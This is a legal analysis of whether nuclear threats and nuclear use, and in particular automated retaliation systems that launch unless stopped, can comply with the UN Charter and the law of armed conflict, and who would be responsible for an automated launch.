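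At least ten of the 14 judges considered nuclear use generally or always unlawful, even though the vote on the paragraph was tied. The ten include the seven who supported the paragraph and three who opposed it because they found it too permissive. Those three, Judges Shahabuddeen, Weeramantry and Koroma, had also voted against the finding that no comprehensive prohibition exists.

The Court said that the destructive power of nuclear weapons "cannot be contained in either space or time", which made their use "scarcely reconcilable" with the law of armed conflict. But it did not have enough facts to conclude that every use would break the law. It also did not accept the argument that small nuclear weapons could be used lawfully, because no state making that argument had specified the circumstances or shown that limited use would not escalate.

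The Court's 1996 finding was about threatening or using nuclear weapons, and it did not declare possession unlawful. Campaigners sometimes overstate the result. *International Court of Justice and its 1996 advisory opinion*, a factsheet from the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, describes it as a ruling that nuclear weapons are "generally illegal".

The judges' words about survival probably leave open whether a nuclear strike that saved a state could also comply with the law of armed conflict. A government might instead read them as permission to ignore that law when its existence is at stake, but the judges' unanimous finding that any nuclear use must comply with it counts strongly against this reading.

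Either way, the open question covers few cases. A country under large-scale nuclear attack could plausibly claim that its survival was at stake. But a conventional strike on a headquarters, which could be enough to trigger a nuclear strike under North Korea's 2022 law, might threaten the regime but not the state's survival.

### When a threat is unlawful

The Court said that threatening to use force is illegal if using it would be illegal "for whatever reason". No state argued otherwise, not even those that rely on deterrence. The Court applied the same principle to the law of armed conflict, so a threat to destroy a city full of civilians would be unlawful even if the state making it was the victim of aggression.

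Threatening force to take another state's territory is illegal, so the Russian threat in the Estonia experiments, which was meant to protect a conquest, would be unlawful. A threat to answer a nuclear attack is harder to assess, because its legality depends on what the state intends to strike and with which weapons. Claiming to be bluffing would hardly help a government whose plans were unlawful, since deterrence works only if others believe the threat.

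In *On the Legality of Nuclear Deterrence*, Highsmith (2019) argues that deterrence, at least of a nuclear attack, consists of many possible responses to many possible attacks. He concludes that it is too unspecific and conditional for lawyers to analyse as they would an immediate threat to use a particular weapon. Highsmith was a US State Department lawyer for 30 years and acknowledges that this may have biased him.

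Highsmith's argument has some merit, because nobody can estimate the civilian harm from a strike without knowing the target or the size of the warhead. But governments do prepare detailed plans, even if they keep them secret. The argument would be weaker still for a state that announced a preset response to a defined attack, as a state with an automated system might.

### Could any nuclear use comply?

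Moxley, Burroughs and Granoff (2011), in *Nuclear Weapons and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, conclude that any use of nuclear weapons would violate the law of armed conflict, and that deterrence violates it too. Their case depends heavily on the requirement that an attacker be able to control a weapon's effects, since he must judge them before he strikes. They argue that distinction, proportionality and necessity each impose this requirement.

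The size of the weapons makes this argument hard to dismiss. A 300-kiloton warhead is about 23 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, and most deployed weapons have yields of several hundred kilotons. Moxley and colleagues quote Stansfield Turner, a former CIA director, who wrote that the flash from a large explosion could start fires over nearly 100 square miles. They also cite estimates that a nuclear war between India and Pakistan could cause a famine that kills a billion people. Like Highsmith, they are not neutral, because Moxley's co-author Burroughs headed one of the groups that had campaigned for the advisory opinion.

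The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, adopted in 2017 and in force since 2021, forbids its members to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. It binds only its members, and no nuclear-armed state has joined.

Some supporters hope that the treaty will change customary law, which would bind the nuclear states as well. The 1996 opinion gives these supporters limited encouragement. Large majorities in the General Assembly had called for a ban year after year, but the Court found that reliance on deterrence had kept a customary prohibition from forming, and the nuclear states and their allies still rely on it.

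The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, supports a ban on nuclear weapons and considers it extremely doubtful that any nuclear use could comply with that law. Its position is close to that of Moxley and colleagues, but leaves a little room for a lawful use in theory.

Before the 1996 opinion, Britain argued in a written statement to the Court that a low-yield weapon might cause few civilian casualties if used against warships on the high seas or troops in a sparsely populated area. The best argument for this view is that the law judges each attack by its expected effects, and a small nuclear explosion in mid-ocean might kill fewer civilians than a conventional raid on a city. The United States took a similar position. Its military manual requires nuclear attacks to be directed at military targets and prohibits those that would cause excessive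 civilian harm. Its official guidance also rules out intentionally targeting civilian populations.

The warship example is a good answer to the claim that every conceivable use is illegal, though escalation could still make such a strike far more harmful than it looked. The example does little to justify large-scale retaliation against targets on land, which automated deterrence usually threatens. Highsmith concedes that if the United States carried out its nuclear plans, others might well judge the strikes disproportionate or find that they failed to distinguish civilians from soldiers. He is more confident that deterrence is legal than that the threatened strikes would be.

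In *The Conduct of Nuclear Hostilities*, Boothby and Heintschel von Heinegg, two specialists in the law of armed conflict, assess each nuclear attack separately, applying the ordinary targeting rules one by one. They treat missile launchers and nuclear command centres as lawful targets, and hold that heavy civilian losses are not automatically excessive if the military advantage is great enough.

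In practice their approach is stricter than it sounds:

- The attacker must be close to certain of the military advantage, and must be able to explain what it is.
- Ending the war sooner does not justify an otherwise unlawful nuclear strike.
- An attack meant only to send the enemy a political message has no military objective.
- If conventional bombs would destroy a port just as reliably with less civilian harm, the attacker has to use them.
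- Planners must count indirect harm they should expect, including the spread of radioactive contamination.

The commentary on the main targeting treaty excludes advantages that would appear only in the long term. This would make it difficult to justify a strike meant to restore a country's reputation for retaliating and so deter some future enemy.

The case-by-case approach fits the 1996 opinion best, because the Court refused to declare nuclear use either always unlawful or lawful in some defined case. For large warheads near cities, it will usually lead to the same result as Moxley and colleagues' argument. But it requires someone to examine the particular target, weapon and circumstances, which is hard for a leader with only a few minutes to decide.

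### The treaty rules that nuclear states reject

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, contains the most detailed targeting rules. Britain and France have joined it but say that it does not regulate nuclear weapons. Britain declared when it ratified the treaty in 1998 that "the rules introduced by the Protocol" apply only to conventional weapons. Hansard (1998), the record of Parliament, shows that the government drew particular attention to this statement.

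France had objected earlier, at the conference that negotiated the treaty. Its delegation expressed "the most categorical reservations" about several targeting articles because of their implications for French defence policy, according to a statement reproduced by the ICRC. France did not join until 2001, when it declared that the Protocol concerns only conventional weapons.

The Dutch Treaty Database's *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* shows that, among the other nuclear states, Russia, China and North Korea are parties to the Protocol. The United States and Pakistan have signed but never ratified it, and India and Israel have done neither. China's only listed reservation concerns extradition and North Korea has none, so on paper the Protocol restricts those two countries' nuclear weapons more tightly than Britain's or America's.

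The British exemption covers only rules that the Protocol introduced. Many of the Protocol's provisions restate existing customary law, which the Court held in 1996 still binds every state. The French declaration is broader, but it too concerns only the Protocol and cannot override customary law.

Boothby and Heintschel von Heinegg treat the bans on attacking civilians, on indiscriminate attacks and on attacks that cause excessive civilian harm as custom that applies to all nuclear use. So does the duty to take constant care to spare civilians. The newer rules, which Britain and France can exclude, include these:

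- a ban on warfare expected to cause widespread, long-term and severe damage to the environment
- a duty to choose the target least dangerous to civilians when several offer a similar military advantage
- a ban on treating separate military targets in a town as one large target

Even here, the exemption may make little difference. A state that used a nuclear weapon against a whole town because it contained several barracks would almost certainly break the customary ban on indiscriminate attacks.

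Lawyers disagree about whether the Protocol's detailed precautions, such as verifying the target and cancelling an attack that turns out to be unlawful, apply to nuclear weapons. Some think that the Protocol introduced these precautions as new rules and that only the general duty of constant care applies. Boothby and Heintschel von Heinegg reply that most of these precautions are part of constant care. This is persuasive, since it is hard to see how an attacker could take constant care without checking what was at the target.

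The largest practical gap concerns the environment. In comments on draft UN principles for protecting the environment in war, France (2022) referred back to its declarations, and CEOBS's *The United Kingdom's practice on the protection of the environment* finds that Britain considers nuclear weapons exempt from the core environmental rules. Customary law still forbids wanton destruction of nature, and the Court expects states to consider environmental damage when they assess necessity and proportionality.

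France has also declared that the war-crimes article in the statute of the International Criminal Court covers only conventional weapons. The Lawyers Committee on Nuclear Policy's *The French “Interpretative Declaration” Regarding Nuclear Weapons* argues that this declaration has no legal effect because it is a reservation, and the statute does not allow reservations.

### Who must judge, and when

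Under the targeting rules, the lawfulness of a decision depends on the information reasonably available at the time, so a commander who attacks a civilian building after a careful but mistaken assessment may have acted lawfully. Boothby and Heintschel von Heinegg argue, however, that poor information does not license anyone to "fire blind". The UN Charter's wording is stricter because it permits self-defence if an attack "occurs". Lawyers disagree about whether a reasonable but mistaken belief that an attack has occurred is enough to justify self-defence.

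Several people share the responsibility for a nuclear strike. They include the planners, meaning everyone who helps choose the aim point, the size of the warhead or the route, perhaps years before a crisis. The final decision usually belongs to the head of government. If a senior commander then learns that the target may no longer be lawful, he has to tell the decision-maker in time.

A submarine captain may know nothing about the target except its coordinates. He has to rely on the people who planned and ordered the strike, unless he has information showing that the order is clearly wrong. Compliance with the rules therefore depends heavily on whether someone higher up has properly assessed the strike.

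Anyone who can stop an attack must do so if it becomes clear that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. Britain has declared that this duty covers only people with the authority and the practical means to cancel the attack. The duty ends at launch if nobody can divert or disarm the missile. Boothby and Heintschel von Heinegg think that a way to abort the missile in flight would be highly desirable, but that the law probably does not require one. They write that caution before giving the order "should be extreme" if headquarters has no continuous link to the launch crew.

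Attackers must also warn civilians unless circumstances do not permit it. Boothby and Heintschel von Heinegg expect that a strategic nuclear attack will usually require a warning, but they accept that there may be a reason not to give one if it could prompt the enemy to fire its remaining missiles. Because of that risk, it seems doubtful that rapid retaliation would usually require a warning.

The table sets out the judgements that these rules require when people decide. "The leader" means whoever has authority to order nuclear use.

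| Rule | Judgement required | Who must make it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armed attack | Has another state attacked, or begun to? | The leader, relying on warning officers | Before ordering any force |
| Necessity | Would anything short of this force stop the attack? | The leader | Before the order, and again as the war changes |
| Proportionality in self-defence | Does the whole response stay within what is needed to halt or repel the attack? | The leader | From the first strike until the fighting ends |
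| Distinction, including verification | Is each target military now, and has the attacker done everything feasible to check? | Planners and the leader | When choosing the target, and again before launch |
| Ban on indiscriminate attacks | Can the attacker aim the weapon at the target and limit its effects, given the weather and surroundings? | Planners and the leader | When choosing the weapon, and again before launch |
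| Proportionality in attack | Is the expected civilian harm excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage? | Planners estimate; the leader decides | Before launch, using the latest information |
| Choice of weapon and method | Would another option bring the same advantage with less civilian harm? | Planners and the leader | During planning and at the final decision |
| Unnecessary suffering | Would the weapon harm enemy soldiers more than the military aim makes unavoidable? | Those who select the weapon | Before anyone approves its use |
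| Constant care | What more can each person do to spare civilians? | Everyone involved, according to role | Throughout planning and execution |
| Warning | Can civilians receive a useful warning without defeating the attack? | Planners and the leader | Early enough for civilians to act |
| Cancellation or suspension | Has new information shown that the attack would be unlawful? | Anyone with the authority and means to stop it | Until nobody can stop the weapon |

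## What changes in law when the machine launches unless stopped

A person must make every judgement that the law requires before a nuclear strike, but no treaty specifies where in the launch process that person must be. Crawford (2026), in *The Need for an International Law-Informed Code of Conduct for Nuclear Command*, finds no treaty that mentions nuclear command and control, and no rule on how a state must organise it. A state would therefore not break the law merely by automating its retaliation. But automation changes when a person makes the required judgements and how much that person can know at the time.

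With a human in the loop, a leader orders the launch, and lawyers would judge that order by the information reasonably available to her at the time. With a human on the loop, the last thing a person must do is switch the system on. A supervisor may intervene later, but the system can launch without anyone ordering it to.

The duty to verify a target binds the people who "plan or decide upon" an attack. A supervisor who does nothing has hardly decided upon one, and a machine has no legal duties, so the duty falls on the planners and the leader who activated the system. Lawyers would therefore have to assess the earlier decision to activate it, which might come minutes or months before the launch.

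The law allows some delay between the decision to attack and the attack itself. *The Conduct of Nuclear Hostilities* gives the example of planners who decide on Monday to attack a compound containing nuclear material on Wednesday. On Tuesday, displaced civilians settle beside the fence. The attackers must then at least suspend the attack until they work out how many civilians it would now harm. Monday's decision could be lawful, but someone had to keep watching the compound and be able to call off the attack. A supervisor with a veto preserves part of that safeguard, which is lost if nobody can stop the system after activation.

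A leader might also activate the system in peacetime, before most of the law of armed conflict applies. That law would apply by the time the missiles flew, so the leader would have to judge whether a strike would be lawful in a war that had not yet started.

### Has there been an attack, and whose was it?

A state may use force in self-defence only against an armed attack. A leader in the loop can ask her officers what happened and who did it. In an automated system, the designers have to answer those questions beforehand by choosing a trigger.

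Nuclear explosions on home soil are a more reliable trigger than radar tracks, but an explosion alone does not identify the attacker. An accident at the state's own weapons depot or a strike by a third country might look much the same to the sensors. If the plan aims every missile at one rival, a mistake about the attacker would turn retaliation into an unprovoked nuclear attack. Designers could require a matching missile track from the rival's territory, but that would not cover a missile launched from a submarine.

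*Artificial Intelligence and the Resort to Force* (Deeks, 2018) discusses a conventional version of this problem. Estonian and Russian patrols, each with an armed robot, meet on a snowy border. An Estonian soldier trips and accidentally fires his rifle. The Russian robot reacts to the shots at once, whereas a Russian soldier might have seen that he had tripped.

Lawyers disagree about whether a reasonable mistake can excuse force in self-defence. If it can, the mistake would have to be reasonable when the leader activated the system, and her evidence then would be largely test results. How long she left the system on would therefore matter a great deal. Suppose testing indicated a one in 1,000 chance of a false launch per day (an invented figure). The risk would be about 0.2% over a two-day crisis and about 31% over a year. Even 0.2% is alarming for a nuclear weapon, but a leader who accepted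 31% could hardly claim to have acted reasonably. If the authorisation lapsed every day unless she renewed it, her judgement would at least be recent.

Necessity is harder to settle in advance. Before ordering a strike, a leader has to consider whether anything milder would stop the attack, and she may learn that it has already stopped. An enemy that had launched a missile by mistake would try to tell her so then. If the system treats a dead communications link as a sign of decapitation, the failure that helps to trigger the launch could also block that message.

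These conditions still apply when a human supervises the weapon. *Autonomous Weapons and the Right to Self-Defence* assesses supervised weapons, among others, against the traditional criteria. McFarland (2021), in *Autonomous Weapons and The Jus Ad Bellum*, warns that using autonomous weapons in self-defence may do more harm than good to international peace.

The whole response must also stay within what is needed to halt or repel the attack. In *The Rule of Law and the Role of Strategy in U.S. Nuclear Doctrine* (2021), Sagan and Weiner argue that if the United States could not destroy Russia's remaining weapons after a limited Russian nuclear strike, it should choose a more limited response aimed at restoring deterrence. They base this on the duty to take precautions, but it is also relevant to self-defence. A conventional reply might look weak, while a nuclear one might provoke further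 attacks. Judging which would work better requires intelligence and an assessment of what Russia's leaders want.

A preset plan could include several responses of different sizes. The system would have to select one using sensor data, such as the number and location of explosions, which reveals little about what the enemy intends to do next. If the plan included only a massive response, that response would be proportionate to very few attacks.

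### Targets that may have changed

Attackers must do everything feasible to check that each target is military. A government that builds a system to fire when nobody is left to make that check has chosen those conditions, though it might argue that no check was feasible at launch. According to *The Conduct of Nuclear Hostilities*, an attack cannot go ahead if the available information doesn't show whether the target is lawful.

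A submarine base will probably still be a submarine base in a month, but a mobile launcher may leave within an hour. A target counts as military only if destroying it would offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. This requirement can conflict with safety, because a system that waits for explosions is less likely to act on a false alarm, but by then the enemy may have fired the missiles that the plan aims to destroy. It would be hard to identify a military advantage in destroying an empty silo that the enemy could not reload.

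Software could update some of the estimates of civilian harm. It could use the wind forecast to predict where fallout would go and cancel strikes on targets upwind of a city. It could also check whether fallout would reach neutral countries, which Crawford says a launching state would have to consider. But it could not calculate whether the expected harm is excessive, because no common scale exists for deaths and military advantage. A leader could set a limit for each target in advance, such as ruling out a strike on a particular bunker if it would kill more than 5,000 civilians. The limit would reflect a human judgement, though one based on the military value she expected the bunker to have.

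Lawyers can do some of this work before a crisis. Sagan and Weiner report that legal officers at US Strategic Command formally review all American nuclear war plans, and lawyers could review plans for automated retaliation too. Such a review can also catch strikes that would be unlawful whatever was learned later. For example, if planners pick a military target because bombing it will kill many civilians nearby, Sagan and Weiner consider the strike an unlawful attack on those civilians.

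### What the supervisor has to stop

Once the system is on, the supervisor's main legal duty is to cancel or suspend a strike that turns out to be unlawful. This duty, unlike the duty to verify, does not depend on what is feasible.

An officer on the loop may therefore break the law by failing to stop an unlawful attack, whereas an officer in the loop who fails to act launches nothing and so breaks no targeting rule.

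Doubt also has a different legal effect. An officer in the loop who can't tell whether a target is lawful must not fire at it. An officer on the loop with the same doubts may have no clear duty to intervene, because the duty to cancel arises only when it "becomes apparent" that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. If the officer doesn't intervene, the missile will launch. The general duty of constant care narrows this gap, since new information that raised serious doubts would be a reason to suspend the attack, but a supervisor may have received no information.

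Designers could make the duty easier to carry out. A supervisor needs to see what the system is about to strike, and she needs controls that let her pause the plan, cancel it or remove single targets from it. If three strikes out of a hundred are unlawful and she can only cancel the whole plan, she has to cancel all hundred to obey the law. She might not do that if she believes her country is under nuclear attack.

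### Retaliation against cities

The ban on attacking civilians rules out a plan aimed at cities, whether a person or a machine carries it out. A government defending such a plan would probably have to rely on belligerent reprisal, an otherwise unlawful act of war that a state claims is lawful because it is meant to make an enemy stop violating the laws of war.

Boothby and Heintschel von Heinegg (2021) set out the conditions for a lawful reprisal in *Weapons Law as It Applies to Nuclear Weapons*. The enemy must already have violated the law of armed conflict. The victim must inquire carefully into whether a reprisal is justified, and must have exhausted other ways of making the enemy comply. National leaders must authorise the reprisal and announce it publicly. It must be proportionate to the violation and may not serve as revenge or punishment.

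Britain made a more explicit promise when it joined Additional Protocol I in 1998. It reserved the right to answer serious and deliberate attacks on civilians with measures that the treaty would otherwise forbid, but solely to compel the enemy to stop. Britain would act only if the enemy ignored a formal warning, and then "only after a decision taken at the highest level of government". The measures would be proportionate, would not breach the 1949 Geneva Conventions and would end when the violations did.

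A preset plan would struggle with most of these conditions:

- Sensors can register an explosion, but an explosion is not necessarily a violation. A nuclear strike on warships at sea might comply with the law of armed conflict. Rymarczyk (2025) notes that reprisals answer only breaches of that law, so the enemy's having started the war is not enough. He also rules out any reprisal that comes before the violation, however certain the violation seems. That would make a reprisal launched on warning very hard to defend.
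- A machine could wait, or broadcast a recorded demand, before treating force as the last resort. It could not negotiate or notice that a neutral government was mediating.
- A government could publish a warning in peacetime, which might serve as the public announcement. It would not meet Britain's terms, under which the enemy must have ignored a demand to stop violations that had already begun.
- The system could fire as many warheads as it had detected explosions, but ten explosions over missile silos might kill fewer civilians than one over a city. The British military manual also rejects the argument that only an excessive reply would work.
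- A president could approve the plan when she activated it. This might satisfy a general requirement of national authorisation, but Britain's wording puts the decision after the failed warning.

A destroyed state may also be unable to serve the required purpose, which is to induce the enemy to comply. If the enemy is still attacking, retaliation might persuade it to spare the state's remaining cities or those of an ally. But somebody has to tell the enemy what would end the retaliation, and then end it. If the leaders are dead and the system fires everything it has, the enemy gains nothing by complying. If the enemy has already finished its attack, there is no violation left to stop, and the retaliation is punishment.

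Supporters of reprisal could reply that the threat of it deters attacks before they happen. Sagan and Weiner quote Abraham Sofaer, then the State Department's legal adviser, who argued in 1987 that renouncing reprisals against civilians would remove "a significant deterrent" that protects them. This is a good reason for a state to want the right of reprisal, but the conditions apply to the reprisal itself, which would happen only after deterrence had failed.

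It is also doubtful whether the right of reprisal still exists. Additional Protocol I forbids reprisals against civilians, but the United States has not joined it and maintained in 1995 that customary law contained no such ban. Boothby and Heintschel von Heinegg agree that the Protocol's restrictions on reprisals are not customary law. In 2000, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that customary law did ban reprisals against civilians. In 2005, the International Committee of the Red Cross found it difficult to conclude that such a ban had formed.

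Sagan and Weiner argue that customary law now prohibits reprisals against civilians. Iran and Iraq both justified bombing each other's cities in the 1980s as retaliation, and the UN Security Council condemned the attacks. A Serb leader offered a similar defence for firing rockets at Zagreb in 1995, and the American ambassador called the attack repugnant. Sagan and Weiner know of no case in which a state justified attacking civilians as reprisal and escaped harsh condemnation. The United States has also stated since 2013 that it will not intentionally target civilians, with no exception for reprisals. Just Security's *The Illegality of Targeting Civilians by Way of Belligerent Reprisal* nevertheless accuses the United States of "calculated ambiguity" and calls for a categorical renunciation.

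The evidence favours Sagan and Weiner, though none of their cases involved a country that had just lost cities to nuclear weapons, and governments might be more forgiving of such a country. Even if the right of reprisal survives, it could hardly justify destroying a city. Reprisals may never be directed at hospitals, the wounded or prisoners of war, and a warhead large enough to destroy a city would destroy its hospitals too.

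### Is an active system an unlawful threat?

Under the 1996 advisory opinion, a threat is unlawful if carrying it out would be unlawful, but merely possessing nuclear weapons is not a threat. Crawford adds that an unlawful threat must be specific, and quotes the Court's phrase "a signalled intention to use force if certain events occur".

An automated system that a government has announced and switched on fits that phrase unusually well, because the government has named the events and arranged the response. Highsmith's argument that deterrence is too unspecific for lawyers to assess would hardly apply to such a system. North Korea's 2022 law is nearly as specific about what would trigger a strike, though it doesn't name the targets.

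A specific threat can still be lawful. A threat to answer a nuclear attack by destroying missile silos in a desert might be as lawful as the strike itself, but if the plan would destroy cities, both the threat and the strike would be unlawful. Jacobs (2021), a lawyer at a US defence institute, thinks in *Left of Launch* that acknowledging the law on threats would have "tremendous ramifications" for policies of assured retaliation, and wants the Pentagon's law of war manual to include a paragraph on nuclear threats, which it now lacks. Past practice offers limited guidance, since Hood and Cormier (2024), in *Nuclear Threats Under International Law Part II*, find that the legality of nuclear threats is often unclear.

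Which rules apply depends partly on when the system is activated. Boothby and Heintschel von Heinegg regard a wartime threat to use nuclear weapons, made to influence what the enemy does, as a method of warfare. They do not regard keeping a nuclear deterrent in peacetime as one, because its link to any fighting is too weak. On this view, a president who switched the system on during a tense peace would mainly have to satisfy the UN Charter. If she did so during a war, her threat would also come under the law of armed conflict.

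Switching on a secret system is probably not a threat in the legal sense, because it signals nothing to anyone. The rule on threats would therefore restrict announced systems most, even though a secret one could launch by mistake just as easily and could not deter anyone.

### Reviewing the system as a weapon

States party to Additional Protocol I must review the legality of any new weapon, means or method of warfare while they are studying, developing or acquiring it. An automated launch system would probably need such a review even if it fired old missiles. Boothby and Heintschel von Heinegg define a means of nuclear warfare to include the warhead's supporting systems, and a method to include the procedures for using it. Those procedures change when a system launches unless stopped instead of launching on command.

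Britain and France might reply that the review requirement is one of the new rules they do not apply to nuclear weapons. Boothby and Heintschel von Heinegg hold that every state has at least an implied obligation to ensure that its nuclear weapons comply with the law that binds it. They admit that too few states conduct reviews for a separate customary rule to have formed. In the advocacy handout *The Unchecked Machine*, Zacher reports that the United States accepts the principle of such reviews through its own policies, and calls for them for every use of AI in nuclear systems.

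Legal reviewers normally consider a weapon's effects, likely targets and general circumstances of use. For an automated system, they would also have to examine the trigger, the length of the veto window, the links that carry a stop order and the target list. A system that was lawful with one trigger could be unlawful with another, so changing the settings would require a new review. The review would also have to be more demanding than usual, because it would replace checks that people would otherwise make before launch. Nobody outside the government is likely to see the result.

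### Can a leader judge in advance?

The main legal disagreement is about whether a person can make the required judgements beforehand by setting the conditions for an attack. *Meaningful human command* (2023) proposes that commanders issue "advance control directives" before they deploy autonomous systems. These are modelled on advance care directives, in which patients record what treatment they would want if they could no longer decide. They would let commanders carefully consider in advance situations that would later leave them no time to think.

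Existing weapons offer some support. *Bombs Bots and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) points out that a broad definition of autonomous weapons covers anti-radiation missiles and many loitering munitions, which militaries already use. *The Conduct of Nuclear Hostilities* accepts that an unmanned aircraft that its crew programmed beforehand may carry out an otherwise lawful nuclear attack. So the law does not require a person to be present when the weapon is launched.

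Lieblich and Benvenisti (2016), in *The obligation to exercise discretion in warfare*, take the opposite view. They regard war as an exercise of executive power over individuals, so a state must exercise proper discretion, as it must when an official decides a case. An official who applies a rigid rule without looking at the case has not exercised discretion, and on this argument neither has a commander who leaves the decision to a program. The wording of the targeting rules also supports them. As *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) restates the rules, feasible precautions must come before each attack, which suggests that one decision about a category of future attacks is not enough. The International Committee of the Red Cross has likewise called for effective supervision of autonomous weapons, with timely intervention and deactivation.

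Both arguments concern autonomous weapons in general, and no author appears to have applied either in detail to nuclear launch. Lowther and McGiffin come closest when they defend their proposal for an American dead hand by arguing that the president has chosen every response, but their argument is about policy rather than law.

Advance judgement seems defensible when the interval is short and the relevant facts are unlikely to change. A leader could reasonably decide in the evening that a submarine base would still be a lawful target at dawn, but she could not decide in peacetime how much force stopping an attack would take when nobody had yet planned it. The comparison with a patient is also imperfect, because an advance care directive covers only the person who signed it.

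Someone who thinks all nuclear use is unlawful might conclude that automation changes little, since a strike would be illegal whether a president ordered it or a timer released it. Moxley and colleagues consider all nuclear use unlawful but don't apply that view to automated launch, and no other author seems to have applied it either.

Colangelo argues in *Duty to Disobey* (2018) that officers have a legal duty to refuse illegal nuclear orders. Sagan and Weiner quote General John Hyten, then head of Strategic Command, who said in 2017 that he would tell a president if an order was illegal and then help find a lawful option. If nearly every nuclear strike is unlawful, a person who can refuse is one of the few safeguards left, and an automated system removes people who could refuse.

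### One strike on a naval base

A hypothetical case shows how the rules would work together. During a crisis, a country activates a system that will fire 200 warheads at a rival's missile fields, ports, command posts and arms factories, some of them in cities. The planners intended it as a response to an all-out attack. Its triggers are a nuclear explosion on the country's territory and a loss of communication with the leadership.

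The rival fires one low-yield warhead at a naval base on a remote coast. It destroys two submarines in dock and kills 900 sailors and 100 civilians. The base also housed a relay station, so the link to the leadership fails. The leaders are alive, and no other missiles are in flight, but both conditions are met.

The strike is an armed attack, and the victim may defend itself. It might sink the submarine that fired, probably with conventional weapons, or attack the base that supports it. Sagan and Weiner argue that a state must choose a more limited response if that could reasonably prevent further nuclear strikes. Launching two hundred warheads would go far beyond such a response. Reprisal would not justify the launch either. The rival may have broken the UN Charter by attacking, but its strike hit a military target, and a court might not find 100 civilian deaths excessive. The victim might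 therefore have no violation of the law of armed conflict on which to base a reprisal.

With a human in the loop, nothing launches when the link fails. The leaders can find another line, learn that there was only one explosion and order a limited response, though it may come hours late. They could also panic and order the launch of all 200 warheads, which would be unlawful, so a human in the loop makes a lawful outcome possible but doesn't guarantee it.

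With a human on the loop, the plan runs unless a stop order arrives within, say, 30 minutes. A leader who reached the system in time would have to cancel the plan because it would plainly be excessive. If she could not reach the system, she would not breach the duty to cancel, but the launch would still be unlawful. Lawyers would then examine the decision to activate the system. A leader could easily foresee that one bomb might destroy a relay station, so she should probably have insisted on a different trigger or a smaller plan.

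With a human out of the loop, the warheads leave even if engineers repair the link within ten minutes. The leaders can only watch.

| | Human in the loop | Human on the loop | Human out of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happens when the link fails | No launch | Launch after 30 minutes, unless a stop order arrives | Launch |
| Armed attack | Real; leaders can identify the attacker before they respond | Real; the trigger does not identify the attacker | Real; the trigger does not identify the attacker |
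| Necessity | Leaders can choose something milder | A supervisor can stop the plan but not replace it in time | Nobody considers it after activation |
| Proportionality in self-defence | A limited order could comply; the full plan would not | The plan does not comply | The plan does not comply |
| Target verification | Staff can check again before launch | Depends on earlier checks and on what the supervisor can see | Depends entirely on earlier checks |
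| Proportionality in attack | Leaders can leave out targets in cities | Strikes in cities are probably excessive | Strikes in cities are probably excessive |
| Duty to cancel or suspend | Applies until launch | Applies if the supervisor can get through | Nobody can carry it out |
| Belligerent reprisal | Probably unavailable | Probably unavailable | Probably unavailable |

A trigger that required explosions at 20 sites in different regions would have prevented the strike on the base from causing this launch. The planned response would also have matched any attack that triggered it much more closely. But a rival that learned the threshold could destroy 19 sites without triggering the system, and a person would then have to order any reply.

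## Who answers for an automated launch

In the naval base example, the automated system could launch 200 warheads from their silos without anyone having ordered it. The country that built the system would still be responsible under international law, but a court might struggle to convict any individual.

### The state's responsibility

Crawford explains that a state is responsible for what its armed forces do, even when they disobey instructions or exceed their authority. A government that answers for a disobedient officer can hardly disown a machine that worked as designed, and the victim generally doesn't have to prove that the state meant to break the law. Automation therefore leaves no gap in state responsibility, and the state must stop the unlawful conduct, refrain from repeating it and make reparation.

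If an outside hacker feeds false data to the sensors and the system launches as designed, the launch is still the state's act, but it may not be if the hacker takes over the system and sends the launch order. The state could still be at fault for leaving the system vulnerable, because international law requires the care that a reasonable government would take. Crawford infers that states must take steps to minimise the risk of an accidental launch. She adds that the same duty might oblige a state to warn others if one of its missiles is heading towards them by mistake.

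Getting reparation would be difficult because the International Court of Justice can hear a claim only if both states accept its jurisdiction. Among the nuclear-armed states, only Britain, India and Pakistan have accepted it in advance, all with exceptions, and since 2017 Britain has excluded nearly all disputes about nuclear weapons.

### Could an honest mistake excuse the state?

In 2001 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, listed the circumstances that can excuse a state for breaking international law. Mistake is not on the list, so a government seeking to excuse a launch triggered by a false sensor report would have to rely on one of the listed circumstances.

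Neither force majeure nor necessity fits an automated launch well. Force majeure covers an irresistible force or unforeseen event that makes it impossible to obey the law, but not if the state caused the situation or accepted the risk of it. A state that connects sensors to missiles has accepted the risk that the sensors will fail. Necessity can excuse an act that was the only way to avert a grave danger, but not one that seriously damages another country's essential interests, as a nuclear strike on its territory would.

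The government's best argument would be that it reasonably believed it was acting in self-defence. The International Court of Justice gave that argument little support in the *Oil Platforms* case of 2003. The United States had attacked Iranian oil platforms after a missile hit a tanker and a mine damaged an American warship. The Court required the United States to prove that Iran was responsible, found that it had not, and called the test of necessity "strict and objective".

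Supporters of a more lenient rule can reply that a state can't wait for certainty when missiles may be minutes away. State practice is ambiguous. After the Vincennes shot down the Iranian airliner, the United States maintained that the crew had acted in self-defence, but in 1996 it agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million without admitting liability.

Even a lenient rule would be hard to apply to an automated launch, because someone must have reasonably believed that an attack was under way. A president who orders a strike after both satellite and radar warnings of missiles believes that this particular attack is real, whereas one who switched the system on last week believed only that it would probably recognise an attack if one came. A supervisor may have believed the alarm, but the launch did not depend on her belief. A government could plead that it had tested the algorithm thoroughly,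 which might show that it was careful, but not that anyone had judged the evidence of this attack.

### The leader, the designers and the supervisor

The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court, generally requires intent and knowledge. The accused must have meant to do the act, and must have meant its consequences or known that they would follow "in the ordinary course of events". In 2009, in the case against the Congolese politician Jean-Pierre Bemba, judges interpreted that phrase as requiring near certainty, so recklessness is not enough.

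Suppose a leader activates an automated system aimed at cities, and the enemy then attacks. The system launches as she intended, so she could hardly blame the computer. Having hoped it would never fire would be a weak defence, since a homeowner who rigs a shotgun to his front door also intends to shoot whoever opens it, even if he hopes nobody will.

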